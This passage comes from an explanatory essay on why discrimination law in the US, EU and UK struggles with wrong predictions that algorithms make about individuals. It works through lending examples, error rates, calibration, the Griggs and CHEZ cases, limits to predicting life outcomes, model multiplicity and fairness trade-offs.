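# Why Non-Discrimination Law Struggles with Wrong Predictions about Individuals

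## How predictions become decisions, and what discrimination law forbids

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords, schools and public authorities from treating people worse because of traits such as ethnicity, sex or religion, which lawyers call protected grounds. Most of the rules date from the 1960s to the early 2000s, and legislators wrote them with human decision-makers in mind, such as a plant manager who keeps Black workers in the worst-paid department. Many organisations now leave all or much of the decision to a computer program that uses statistics about other people to predict whether a person will repay a loan, do well in a job or cheat on a benefit claim.

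Such a statistic can be right about the group and wrong about many of its members. A bank then refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, or an agency investigates someone who did nothing wrong. These people often feel unfairly treated, and often with reason, but unfair treatment is not always unlawful discrimination. How far the two overlap in US, EU and UK law depends on simple arithmetic and on the order in which courts ask their questions.

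### One lender, 100 applicants

A lender might hold records of its earlier customers' income, jobs, addresses and old debts, and of whether each customer repaid. A program searches these records for correlations with default (failure to repay). This produces a predictive model, a rule learned from past cases that scores a new person's chance of some outcome. Many of these models are built with machine learning, which Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) roughly summarises as "data-driven predictions" in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation.

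Suppose 100 people apply for a loan. The model gives 50 of them a 4% chance of default, another 25 a 12% chance, and the remaining 25 a 60% chance. The lender then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the decision changes from loan to refusal. If it picks 30%, 75 people get a loan and 25 do not. Some lenders let the program send out the refusals automatically. Others have an employee review the score first, though Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the employee may lack the time or context to do more than rubber-stamp it.

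Suppose also that an all-knowing observer could see what each applicant would do with the money. (A real lender cannot. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.) The observer could fill in this table:

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused** (score above the threshold) | 15 | 10 (false positives) | 25 |
| **Granted** (score below the threshold) | 5 (false negatives) | 70 | 75 |
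| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is, here 20 in 100. The selection rate is the share of people who receive the favourable decision, rightly or wrongly, here 75 in 100. The lender can work out the selection rate from its own files, without the all-knowing observer.

Measuring the model's mistakes requires the columns. A false positive is a person whom the model wrongly predicts to have the trait it is meant to detect. Here that trait is default, so the false positives are the ten people who were refused but would have repaid. The false positive rate is their share of everyone who would have repaid, which is 10 / 80, or 12.5%. A false negative is a person whom the model wrongly predicts not to have the trait. There are five false negatives among the 20 people who would default, so the false negative rate is 25%. Each of these error rates is the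 share of people with a particular true outcome whom the model gets wrong.

The false positive rate of 12.5% is the chance that the lender refuses a reliable borrower. It is easy to confuse with the share of refusals that were mistakes, which is 40% (ten of 25). Both figures are correct, but they come from dividing the same ten mistakes by different totals.

Calibration concerns the scores before anyone applies a threshold. Of the 25 people with a score of 60%, 15 default. Of the 25 with a score of 12%, three default, and of the 50 with a score of 4%, two do. Each score therefore matches the share of people with that score who default. To check calibration between groups, suppose that 25 of the 100 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and that ten of those 25 have a score of 60%. If six of those ten would default, and nine of the 15 majority applicants with the same score, then 60% means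 the same in both groups and the model is calibrated. If instead three of the ten and 12 of the 15 would default, a loan officer would have to read the same score as 30% for a minority applicant and 80% for a majority applicant. Zuiderveen Borgesius makes this point about judges who receive risk scores for defendants. Without calibration, "high risk" would mean one thing for a Black defendant and something else for a white one.

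A calibrated model still makes many mistakes. The ten wrongly refused borrowers all had a score of 60%, and the score was accurate. The lender's threshold determines how the mistakes are divided between refusing reliable borrowers and accepting future defaulters. If the lender lowers the threshold from 30% to 10%, it also refuses the 25 people with a score of 12%. It then catches 18 of the 20 future defaulters, so the false negative rate falls to 10%. But it also turns away 32 of the 80 reliable borrowers, so the false positive rate rises to 40%. The selection rate drops to 50%. The model and its calibration stay the same, because the lender has only made a business decision about how many good customers it will lose to avoid one bad one.

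Who a mistake harms depends on its direction. When the lender grants a loan to someone who defaults, the lender loses money, and the borrower may come to regret the loan too. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, the mistake harms the applicant. The lender's model predicts default, so this applicant is a false positive, as is an honest claimant whom the benefits office investigates for fraud. In hiring, by contrast, the employer's model predicts merit, so a positive prediction helps the candidate, and an able candidate whom the model predicted to be a poor worker is a false negative.

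The labels depend only on what the model is built to predict. If the lender's engineers rebuilt the model to predict repayment instead of default, the same ten people would become false negatives, at the same rate of 10 / 80, and they would still have no loan. Somebody also has to define the trait before anyone can call a prediction wrong. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether a good employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. Rejecting a candidate may be a mistake under one definition and correct under the other.

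### Direct discrimination, and how *Griggs* added a second kind

US, EU and UK law all distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected ground, as when an employer announces that he will not recruit people with a certain skin colour. The nearest US concept is disparate treatment, where the claimant must prove that the decision-maker intended to discriminate. In the EU, a defendant can justify direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a women's clothing brand that hires only women to model its clothes.

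The lender with the 100 applicants probably does nothing of the kind. It wants its loans repaid, and its data may not include ethnicity. Claims against predictive models therefore tend to rely on indirect discrimination, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Americans call this disparate impact, and the doctrine goes back to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971).

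Duke Power ran a power station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965 it openly kept Black employees in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the four other departments. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the part on employment, came into force, the company dropped its racial rule and required a high school diploma for moving out of Labor. On the day the Act took effect, it also added two standardised tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor. It later let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass mark was close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

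The same requirements applied to everyone, but they affected Black and white candidates differently. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In another case, where the tests included the same two, 58% of white candidates had passed, against 6% of Black candidates. The Court of Appeals found no intention to discriminate and therefore no violation. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment. It held that Congress had also outlawed practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even when the employer has good intentions. An employer who uses such a practice must show that it has a manifest relationship to the job.

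Duke Power could not show that. A vice president testified that the company had expected the requirements to improve the general quality of its workforce, but nobody had meaningfully studied whether they did. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions without a diploma. A diploma rule is a crude predictive model with a threshold, and these men would have been its false negatives if the company had applied it to them. The judges treated them as evidence that the rule measured the wrong thing. They concluded that any test must measure how well a candidate suits the particular job, and not "the person in the abstract".

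### The stages of a claim

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The American case law had considerable influence in Europe, and the EU adopted its own definition in Article 2(2)(b) of the Racial Equality Directive of 2000. It covers "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage" relative to others, unless the defendant can show good grounds for it, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim in a way that is both "appropriate and necessary". The UK's Equality Act 2010 follows the same pattern.

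A claim of indirect discrimination therefore runs through a series of questions, and at each of them one side has to do the proving.

| Stage | US (Title VII, employment) | EU (Racial Equality Directive) | UK (Equality Act 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected ground | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Racial or ethnic origin; other directives cover other grounds | Eight characteristics, among them race, sex, age and disability |
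| Disparity | Claimant proves a substantial adverse impact on the group | Claimant shows facts from which a court may presume a particular disadvantage | Claimant shows a particular disadvantage to the group and to herself |
| Justification | Employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Defendant proves a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means | Defendant proves a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
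| Less discriminatory alternative | Claimant proves that one exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it | Part of "necessary", so for the defendant | Part of proportionality, so for the defendant |

Legal protection against discrimination depends on the setting as well as on the person. In the United States, no general constitutional rule forbids disparate impact, but some statutes do. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) lists credit, employment and housing as the main areas they cover. The EU directives protect a bank's customers against discrimination based on ethnicity and sex, but the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation applies only at work (member states may go further, and the UK did). Some ways of sorting people involve no protected ground. For example, if a shop charges more to users of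 a particular web browser, and browser choice is not a proxy for ethnicity or another protected ground, discrimination law does not apply.

US claimants generally rely on statistical comparisons to establish a disparity, according to a fact sheet from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work. In the lender's case, a court would probably compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group that got a loan. Ten of the 25 minority applicants fell above the threshold, so 15 (60%) got a loan, compared with 60 of the 75 majority applicants (80%). Archived EEOC guidance applies the same analysis to algorithms that employers use to hire, promote and fire.

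EU law shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once the claimant has produced facts that suggest discrimination. This helps claimants less than it may seem to, because they must first persuade the court that discrimination is likely, and the defendant usually has the figures needed to do so.

In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, which Zuiderveen Borgesius uses to work through the stages, the EU's Court of Justice held that a disadvantage need not be especially serious to count. A Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six metres up in districts where many Roma lived, and at 1.70 metres elsewhere. It said it wanted to prevent tampering and theft. Ms Nikolova, who lived in one of the Roma districts, could not read her own meter. The Court held that the directive protected her although she was not Roma, because the measure had disadvantaged her along with her neighbours. Since January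 2024 the Equality Act has contained a similar rule for people who share a group's disadvantage without sharing its protected characteristic.

Most defendants then try to justify the practice. Grossman and colleagues contrast *Griggs* with a technology company that requires its software engineers to have a computer science degree. The requirement excludes proportionally more Black applicants, but it is lawful because the degree teaches skills needed for the job. The US statutory test, "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", can also apply to a threshold alone. Waxman, Lee and colleagues quote the test in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which concerns a dispute over the cutoff score that a Pennsylvania transport authority had set for entry-level applicants.

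In Europe, showing a legitimate aim is rarely difficult. In 2017 the Court of Justice accepted that an employer's wish to look neutral to customers was in principle legitimate, as part of the freedom to conduct a business. Zuiderveen Borgesius infers, with some hesitation, that a shop's wish for more profit may well be legitimate too. A lender that wants to avoid bad loans should have no trouble meeting this requirement, so the argument will be about whether its model is an appropriate and necessary way to avoid them.

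A less discriminatory alternative is another practice that serves the same aim but disadvantages the protected group less. In the US the claimant has to find a feasible one, and Grossman and colleagues note that no court will ask an employer to spend tens of thousands of dollars on assessing each applicant. In the EU and the UK the defendant has to show that the practice was necessary or proportionate, which is difficult if a less discriminatory one would have worked as well. Who has this burden matters a good deal with predictive models, because a rejected applicant, unlike the lender, cannot retrain the model and compare the results.

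The US column of the table describes the law that a private claimant can invoke in court. Federal agencies largely gave up enforcing it in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that, under the office's replacement standard, an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests are job-related. By October, the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Education Department and the Department of Health and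 Human Services also dropped disparate impact for schools and health care, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describe. In a change relevant to lenders, the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact claims in August, in line with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). None of this repeals the 1991 text of Title VII, and an opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind the courts.

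### The gap

A court hearing such a claim never has to decide whether the lender was right about the claimant. The claimant has to show that the practice disadvantages a group defined by a protected ground, and the lender has to show a good reason for the practice as a whole. Even if the claimant would have repaid the loan, that fact doesn't help to establish either point.

Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2018 that non-discrimination law "has little to say about incorrect AI predictions", meaning both false positives and false negatives. He gave the example of a company that refuses loans to everyone in a postcode because most people there pay late, so residents who pay on time are refused too. He thought the gap was more serious in some fields than in others, since a false positive in policing can lead to an arrest, while one in online pricing may cost a few euros. He therefore wanted legislators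 to consider new rules sector by sector.

He immediately qualified the claim by noting that an AI system sometimes makes more errors for minority groups than for the majority. He added in a footnote that its decisions could then amount to prohibited indirect discrimination. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) repeats both the claim and the observation that errors could disproportionately harm certain groups.

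The lender's figures fit the qualification. Suppose that the same proportion of borrowers defaults in each group, one of the 15 minority applicants with a loan and four of the 60 majority applicants with one. The minority then has 18 reliable borrowers, of whom the lender has refused four, or 22%. The majority has 62, of whom the lender has refused six, or just under 10%. A reliable minority applicant is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused, even though the model is calibrated for both groups. A court probably would not consider these two percentages. US courts usually compare selection rates, and Grossman and colleagues think they are right to disregard error rates. But the four minority applicants belong to a group that can show a disadvantage. The six majority applicants were just as creditworthy and got the same refusal, but they have no claim unless, like Ms Nikolova,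 they can show that a measure which disadvantaged a minority also disadvantaged them.

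## From a correct group statistic to a wrong decision about one person

A lender can misjudge people even when its data and arithmetic are correct. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's postcode example, 80% of residents pay their bills late, so a firm refuses loans to everyone who lives there. Suppose 1,000 residents apply, and exactly 80% of them would pay late. Based on their postcode, the firm gives each applicant an 80% chance of late payment, which is above its threshold for refusal. It turns away 800 people who would have paid late and 200 who would have paid on time.

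The firm was right about four residents in five, but wrong about every resident who pays on time. Its model contains only one fact about them, their postcode, which they share with the 800 late payers. Twenty years of punctual payments would make no difference, because the firm doesn't look at them. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a similar example in which an online store charges more in a postcode where 90% of people ignore prices, and a poor student who rents a room there pays the higher price too.

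A group statistic can lead to a wrong decision about one person even when the group's rate is low. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, imagine an electricity company that studies customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. Over five years, 5% of them disappeared, owing €1,000 on average. The company now asks everyone in the group for a deposit of €1,000, while their neighbours pay €100. Alice, like 95% of the group, has never missed a payment.

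This company would expect any given member of the group, including Alice, to pay their bills. It asks for the large deposit because 5% is more than the neighbours' rate of zero. For every 100 customers in the group, it expects to lose €5,000 and collects €100,000 in deposits. Presumably it returns most of that later, but Alice has to come up with the €1,000 first. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius stipulate that the group has the same ethnic mix and share of women as the whole country, so the deposit does not disadvantage a protected group. They admit that this is far-fetched, but some Dutch insurers have used similarly odd criteria, charging more for car insurance if the customer's house number contained a letter, such as 4A or 20C.

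### Which group does Alice belong to?

Alice could reasonably object that her risk is not 5%, but it is hard to say what it is instead. Suppose the group has 1,000 customers, of whom 50 will default. Half have been with the company for more than ten years, and only five of those 500 will default, or 1%. Among the 500 newer customers, 45 will default, or 9%. Alice signed up twelve years ago, so the company could just as correctly give her a risk of 1%. But she has also just started her own business, and perhaps 15% of the customers who do that default. The rates of 5%, 1% and 15% are each correct for a group Alice belongs to.

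Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates it with a man named Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying in the next 12 months. Mortality data is plentiful, but Sam's combination of characteristics is unique, and his calculated risk depends on which of them a statistician uses. If she uses all of them, the group shrinks to Sam alone, leaving her no past deaths to count. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) describes the same problem in medicine, where valid methods based on different risk factors can give one patient very different risks.

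Waiting to see whether Alice defaults does not settle the matter either, because a 5% risk is compatible with both outcomes. As *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains, nobody can measure an individual's probability, but anyone with enough data can test a model on a large group. If the model implies that 5% of a group will default and 9% do, the model is wrong. So "Alice has a 5% risk" means roughly that, of the people who share the features the company chose to look at, five in 100 default. If the company had chosen other features, the number would have been different even though Alice had not changed.

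*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. I think this answer is good enough for the electricity company, which wants its total losses to match its forecast, because any calibrated grouping will achieve that. It is less helpful to Alice, because the company chooses the method. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that, unless prediction is perfect, everyone belongs to some groupings in which the scores are calibrated and to others in which they are not. The 5% is correct for the 1,000 customers together but five times too high for the long-standing ones. Alice would therefore like the company to consider how long someone has been a customer, though a customer who signed up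 last month would not.

### What better data can fix

The obvious remedy is more data, and it works up to a point. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error of any prediction into two parts. Let Y be the outcome (1 for default, 0 for payment), X the facts that the company uses, and f(X) the score. Then, on average,

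E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term after the equals sign is irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes differ among people who have identical inputs to the model. The last term is learning error, the gap between the score and the true rate for those people.

In Alice's group the true rate is 5%, so the irreducible error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Suppose the company has too few records and estimates the rate at 10%. That doubles everyone's score, but the learning error is only (0.10 − 0.05)² = 0.0025. More records of the same kind would remove the learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged.

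The company can reduce the irreducible error only by adding facts, so the name is a little misleading. If it adds the age of the account, it can separate the 1% customers from the 9% customers. This is commercially valuable, since one half of the group is nine times as risky as the other. Yet the irreducible error only falls from 0.0475 to 0.0459, about 3%. Most of the newer customers still pay, and the company still can't predict which ones won't. Researchers usually report this kind of improvement as R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone. Here R² is about 0.03.

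Extra facts also divide the records into more and smaller groups, whose rates are harder to estimate. The survey that Lundberg and colleagues used contains 12,942 variables for each child. Even if each variable were a yes or no, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

### How well researchers can predict a life

That survey follows children born in large US cities around 2000, and it was the basis of the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition whose results appeared in 2020. Hundreds of researchers received data on roughly 4,200 families from the child's birth to age nine. They also received the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict six of these outcomes for the others. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best R² among the 160 submitted models was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03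 for whether a parent had lost a job. The winning models were only modestly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had picked. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) adds that the teams made very similar errors, which suggests that some people's outcomes are hard to predict whatever the method.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. Bella had a stable, happy childhood, but after the last data that the models could use, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, who got 1.75. He was at an online school and had spent that one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. Lola did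 better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was small. A survey could have asked about the neighbour, but a survey taken when Bella was nine could not have included her father's later death, and a human expert making the prediction then would not have known about it either.

Six outcomes is a small sample, and the organisers might have picked unusually hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues therefore predicted 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, 2026). The median R² was 0.03, the same as in the account-age example. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01.

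Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with household income reaching 0.53 and the child's height 0.62. This is somewhat reassuring for lenders, who also often predict something similar to what they have already observed, such as a new debt from old debts, and tend to look less than six years ahead. Lundberg and colleagues name both conditions as likely exceptions to their pessimism. So although these studies show that thousands of facts about a person, and thousands of models, can leave most of the differences between people unexplained, they do not show that credit scores are as poor as predictions of school grades.

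*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that tested whether small surveys or old methods explain poor predictions. The task was to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some of the 147 researchers could use government registers on the whole population and train their models on about four million people. The best register model was an ensemble of decision trees, an established technique. It found 64% of the people who had a child. Only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did so. A fine-tuned large language model scored slightly lower, at 0.57 against 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved the predictions.

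A survey of just 1,382 people gave better predictions than the registers, mainly because it included a question about whether they intended to have children. Of the people the best survey model predicted would have a child, 91% did, but the model missed a third of those who became parents. Sivak and colleagues also simulated a world in which the forecaster knows everyone's age, partner status and intentions, and the only uncertainty comes from chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Even then, the score for the register population would be between 0.88 and 0.96, well above 0.59, so chance in reproduction explains only part of the shortfall.

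Language models have improved a great deal since the competition closed in 2024. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 Germans as sequences of events and trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on them. The model predicted the type of the next event correctly in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional model. It got both the event and the age right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0%, which is a big improvement on timing but still means it got the event, the age or both wrong nearly two times in three.

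Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, also used different data. In 1969, British 11-year-olds wrote short essays on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Wolfram used a language model to turn the essays into numbers, added genetic data and teachers' ratings, and explained 38% of the differences in how far the children eventually got in education. With ordinary survey variables, he got about the same low accuracy as the Fragile Families teams. This is good evidence that part of their "irreducible" error came from the questions in the survey. A lender might have to collect similarly detailed data to do better, and even with such data Wolfram left 62% of the differences unexplained.

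### Equally accurate models that disagree

When so much remains unexplained, many models can be about equally good but give different answers about the same person. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives an example in which one model denies an applicant a loan that an equally accurate model would approve. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that it had used the best model available, whichever of the two it used.

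In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how often this happens with prisoners in Catalonia. Prisons there have used a scoring system since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison after release. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, and applied them to the 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models gave the same answer for 91% of the people. But for about 30% of the people, some 560, at least one model disagreed with the rest.

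The 30% figure includes people about whom 77 models agreed and one did not, so it overstates how often the choice of model would change the outcome. The 91% figure does not show that the disagreement is concentrated on a minority, mostly people with scores near the threshold. The choice of model hardly matters for someone far above or below it. The models weighed the facts about each inmate quite differently, but they largely made their mistakes about the same people. Singh and Castillo note that earlier work on other data often found more disagreement.

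*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper on medical diagnosis, defines a prediction as arbitrary if an equally valid model would have given a different one, whether or not the prediction is correct. For some patients, the result depended on the random seed, the number that starts the random steps in training. Models can also all agree on a wrong prediction. In the Dutch competition, the five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, so choosing a different one of the five would not have corrected the predictions for those people.

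For prisoners, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In their test, this reduced the false positive rate from 43% for a typical single model to 28%. The false negative rate rose from 17% to 31%, so the prisons would have classed as low-risk more people who later came back. Accuracy, averaged over those who came back and those who didn't, stayed about the same. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which can't be worked out from the models.

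### How the lender's costs set the threshold

A commercial lender answers it with its own costs. Suppose it earns a profit g on a loan that the borrower repays and suffers a loss L on a default. If an applicant will repay with probability p, the lender can expect to make

p × g − (1 − p) × L

on the loan, and nothing if it refuses. It should therefore lend if p × g is at least (1 − p) × L. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (L + g) ≥ L, so the rule is to lend if

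p ≥ L / (L + g)

With a loss of €1,000 and a profit of €100, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,100, or about 91%. The table shows what would happen if the lender accepted 100 people with the same calibrated score.

| Chance of repayment | Would repay | Would default | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96 | 4 | +€5,600 |
| 91% | 91 | 9 | +€100 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | −€1,000 |
| 88% | 88 | 12 | −€3,200 |

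At a 90% repayment rate, the lender earns €9,000 from the people who repay and loses €10,000 on those who don't. The lender correctly expects nine in ten to repay, but it is better off refusing all 100 because one default wipes out the profit on ten good loans. It therefore turns down 90 people who would have repaid.

The lender with the 100 applicants refused anyone with a default risk above 30%, so it required at least a 70% chance of repayment. That makes sense if a default costs it about 2.3 times what a good loan earns. With the costs in the table, it could accept a risk of at most about 9%, and it would turn away 40% of its reliable applicants, as it did with the 10% threshold. A more accurate model might well move many reliable applicants above the required 91% chance of repayment, but it wouldn't change that requirement, which depends only on L and g.

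The same statistic can therefore justify opposite decisions. In the postcode where 80% pay late, the firm might lose only €20 in reminders and interest on each late payer and earn €100 from each punctual one. Its threshold for lending would be about a 17% chance of paying on time (20 / 120). The residents have a 20% chance, so the firm should lend to all of them. To defend its refusals, the firm would have to say what late payment costs it, which the 80% figure doesn't measure.

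Instead of refusing, lenders can charge more. At a 90% chance of repayment, the loan breaks even once g reaches about €111, so a slightly higher interest rate would be enough, and the 90 reliable borrowers would pay for the ten defaults. They can also reduce L, as the electricity company does by taking a deposit. Once the company holds €1,000 of Alice's money, a typical default costs it nothing, so the threshold falls to zero and it can supply everyone in the group. Alice gets her electricity, but she has to tie up €1,000 because of what other people did.

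When the lender does refuse, the 90 reliable applicants bear most of the cost. The lender gives up €100 on each of them, and the formula includes that. It does not include what the loan was worth to the applicant, who may have needed a car to get to a new job. Suppose that was €150 on top of the interest, and call it b. If the lender counted it, the rule would become p ≥ L / (L + g + b), and the threshold would drop from 91% to 80%. Everyone in the table would get a loan. (A full calculation would also include the harm to people who borrow and then default, which pushes the threshold back up.)

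A lender has little reason to do this calculation, because it would pay for the extra defaults while the applicants would get the benefit. It doesn't compensate the people it refuses, and it never learns which of them would have repaid. A competitor might lend to them if its model gives them better scores, but one with the same scores and costs will refuse them too. The lender forecasts that refusing the 100 people avoids €10,000 in losses and gives up €9,000 in profit, so a manager who approved the loans would have to justify an expected net loss of €1,000.

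## Why the errors fall unequally on minority groups

The 90 reliable applicants whom the lender turns away are the ones who look, on paper, like people who default. If low incomes, short credit histories or addresses in poor districts are more common in a minority group, a larger share of its reliable members will look risky, even to a lender without prejudice. This imbalance has four common causes, and all of them can affect the same model.

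### Different base rates

Sometimes the predicted outcome is simply more common in one group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom the model was right to flag. For the lender with the 100 applicants, p is 20%, FNR is 25%, and PPV is 60% because 15 of the 25 people it refused would have defaulted. The identity gives an FPR of 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.75, or 12.5%, which matches the table of the lender's decisions.

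The identity comes from counting the people the model flags. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the population. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share it flags wrongly. Dividing the result by 1 − p, the share of people without the trait, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a lender judges two groups of 100 applicants each. In both groups, 60% of the applicants it refuses would have defaulted, and it approves 40% of those who would default.

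| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 30 |
| Would repay | 50 | 70 |
| Refused, would default | 30 | 18 |
| Refused, would repay | 20 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The lender refuses reliable members of Group A more than twice as often as reliable members of Group B. Group A has more refusals, so it also has more mistaken ones, and these fall on fewer reliable people. To refuse only 17% of Group A's reliable members while keeping 60% of refusals correct, the lender would have to refuse only about 13 of the group's 50 future defaulters instead of 30. Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

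A calibrated score can still have a different PPV in each group. Suppose the lender refuses 20 people in each of two groups. In the first, ten have a 40% chance of default and ten have an 80% chance, so 12 would default. In the second, 15 have a 40% chance and five have an 80% chance, so ten would default. The score is calibrated because each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but the PPV is 60% in the first group and 50% in the second.

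*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, future defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and people who would repay also have the same average score in both groups. It proves that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

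The reason is fairly simple. Let x be the average score of the people who would repay, and y the average score of those who would default. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of defaulters, so

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

With a base rate of 50%, this means that x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 30%, x = 3/7 × (1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, so every defaulter has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of zero. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a loan officer who estimates the risks by hand.

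A real score can also miss both goals at once. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit, census and tax records for more than 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. The score therefore understated the risk of Black borrowers relative to white ones. But among people who did not fall behind over that period, Black people had scores 71 points lower on average than white people. Correcting the understated risk would lower Black people's scores further and probably widen the 71-point gap.

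Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, notes that VantageScore, which publishes this score, has reported no statistical bias against protected groups. But VantageScore inferred ethnicity from postcodes, and Bakker and colleagues found that postcodes understate the racial gaps in scores.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. He imagines a caving trip that is too dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they exclude everyone with a long stride. Of the people short enough to go, they wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women and 40 of the 80 men, although men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. To equalise the rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride. This is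 a good argument against treating every gap in error rates as evidence of a biased model. But it depends on the model predicting the right thing and on its scores being calibrated, and neither is always true.

### Too little information about a minority

Groups with the same base rate can still have different error rates if the lender knows less about one of them. Hardt (2014) argues in *How big data is unfair* that models generally improve with more data, and that there is by definition less data about a minority.

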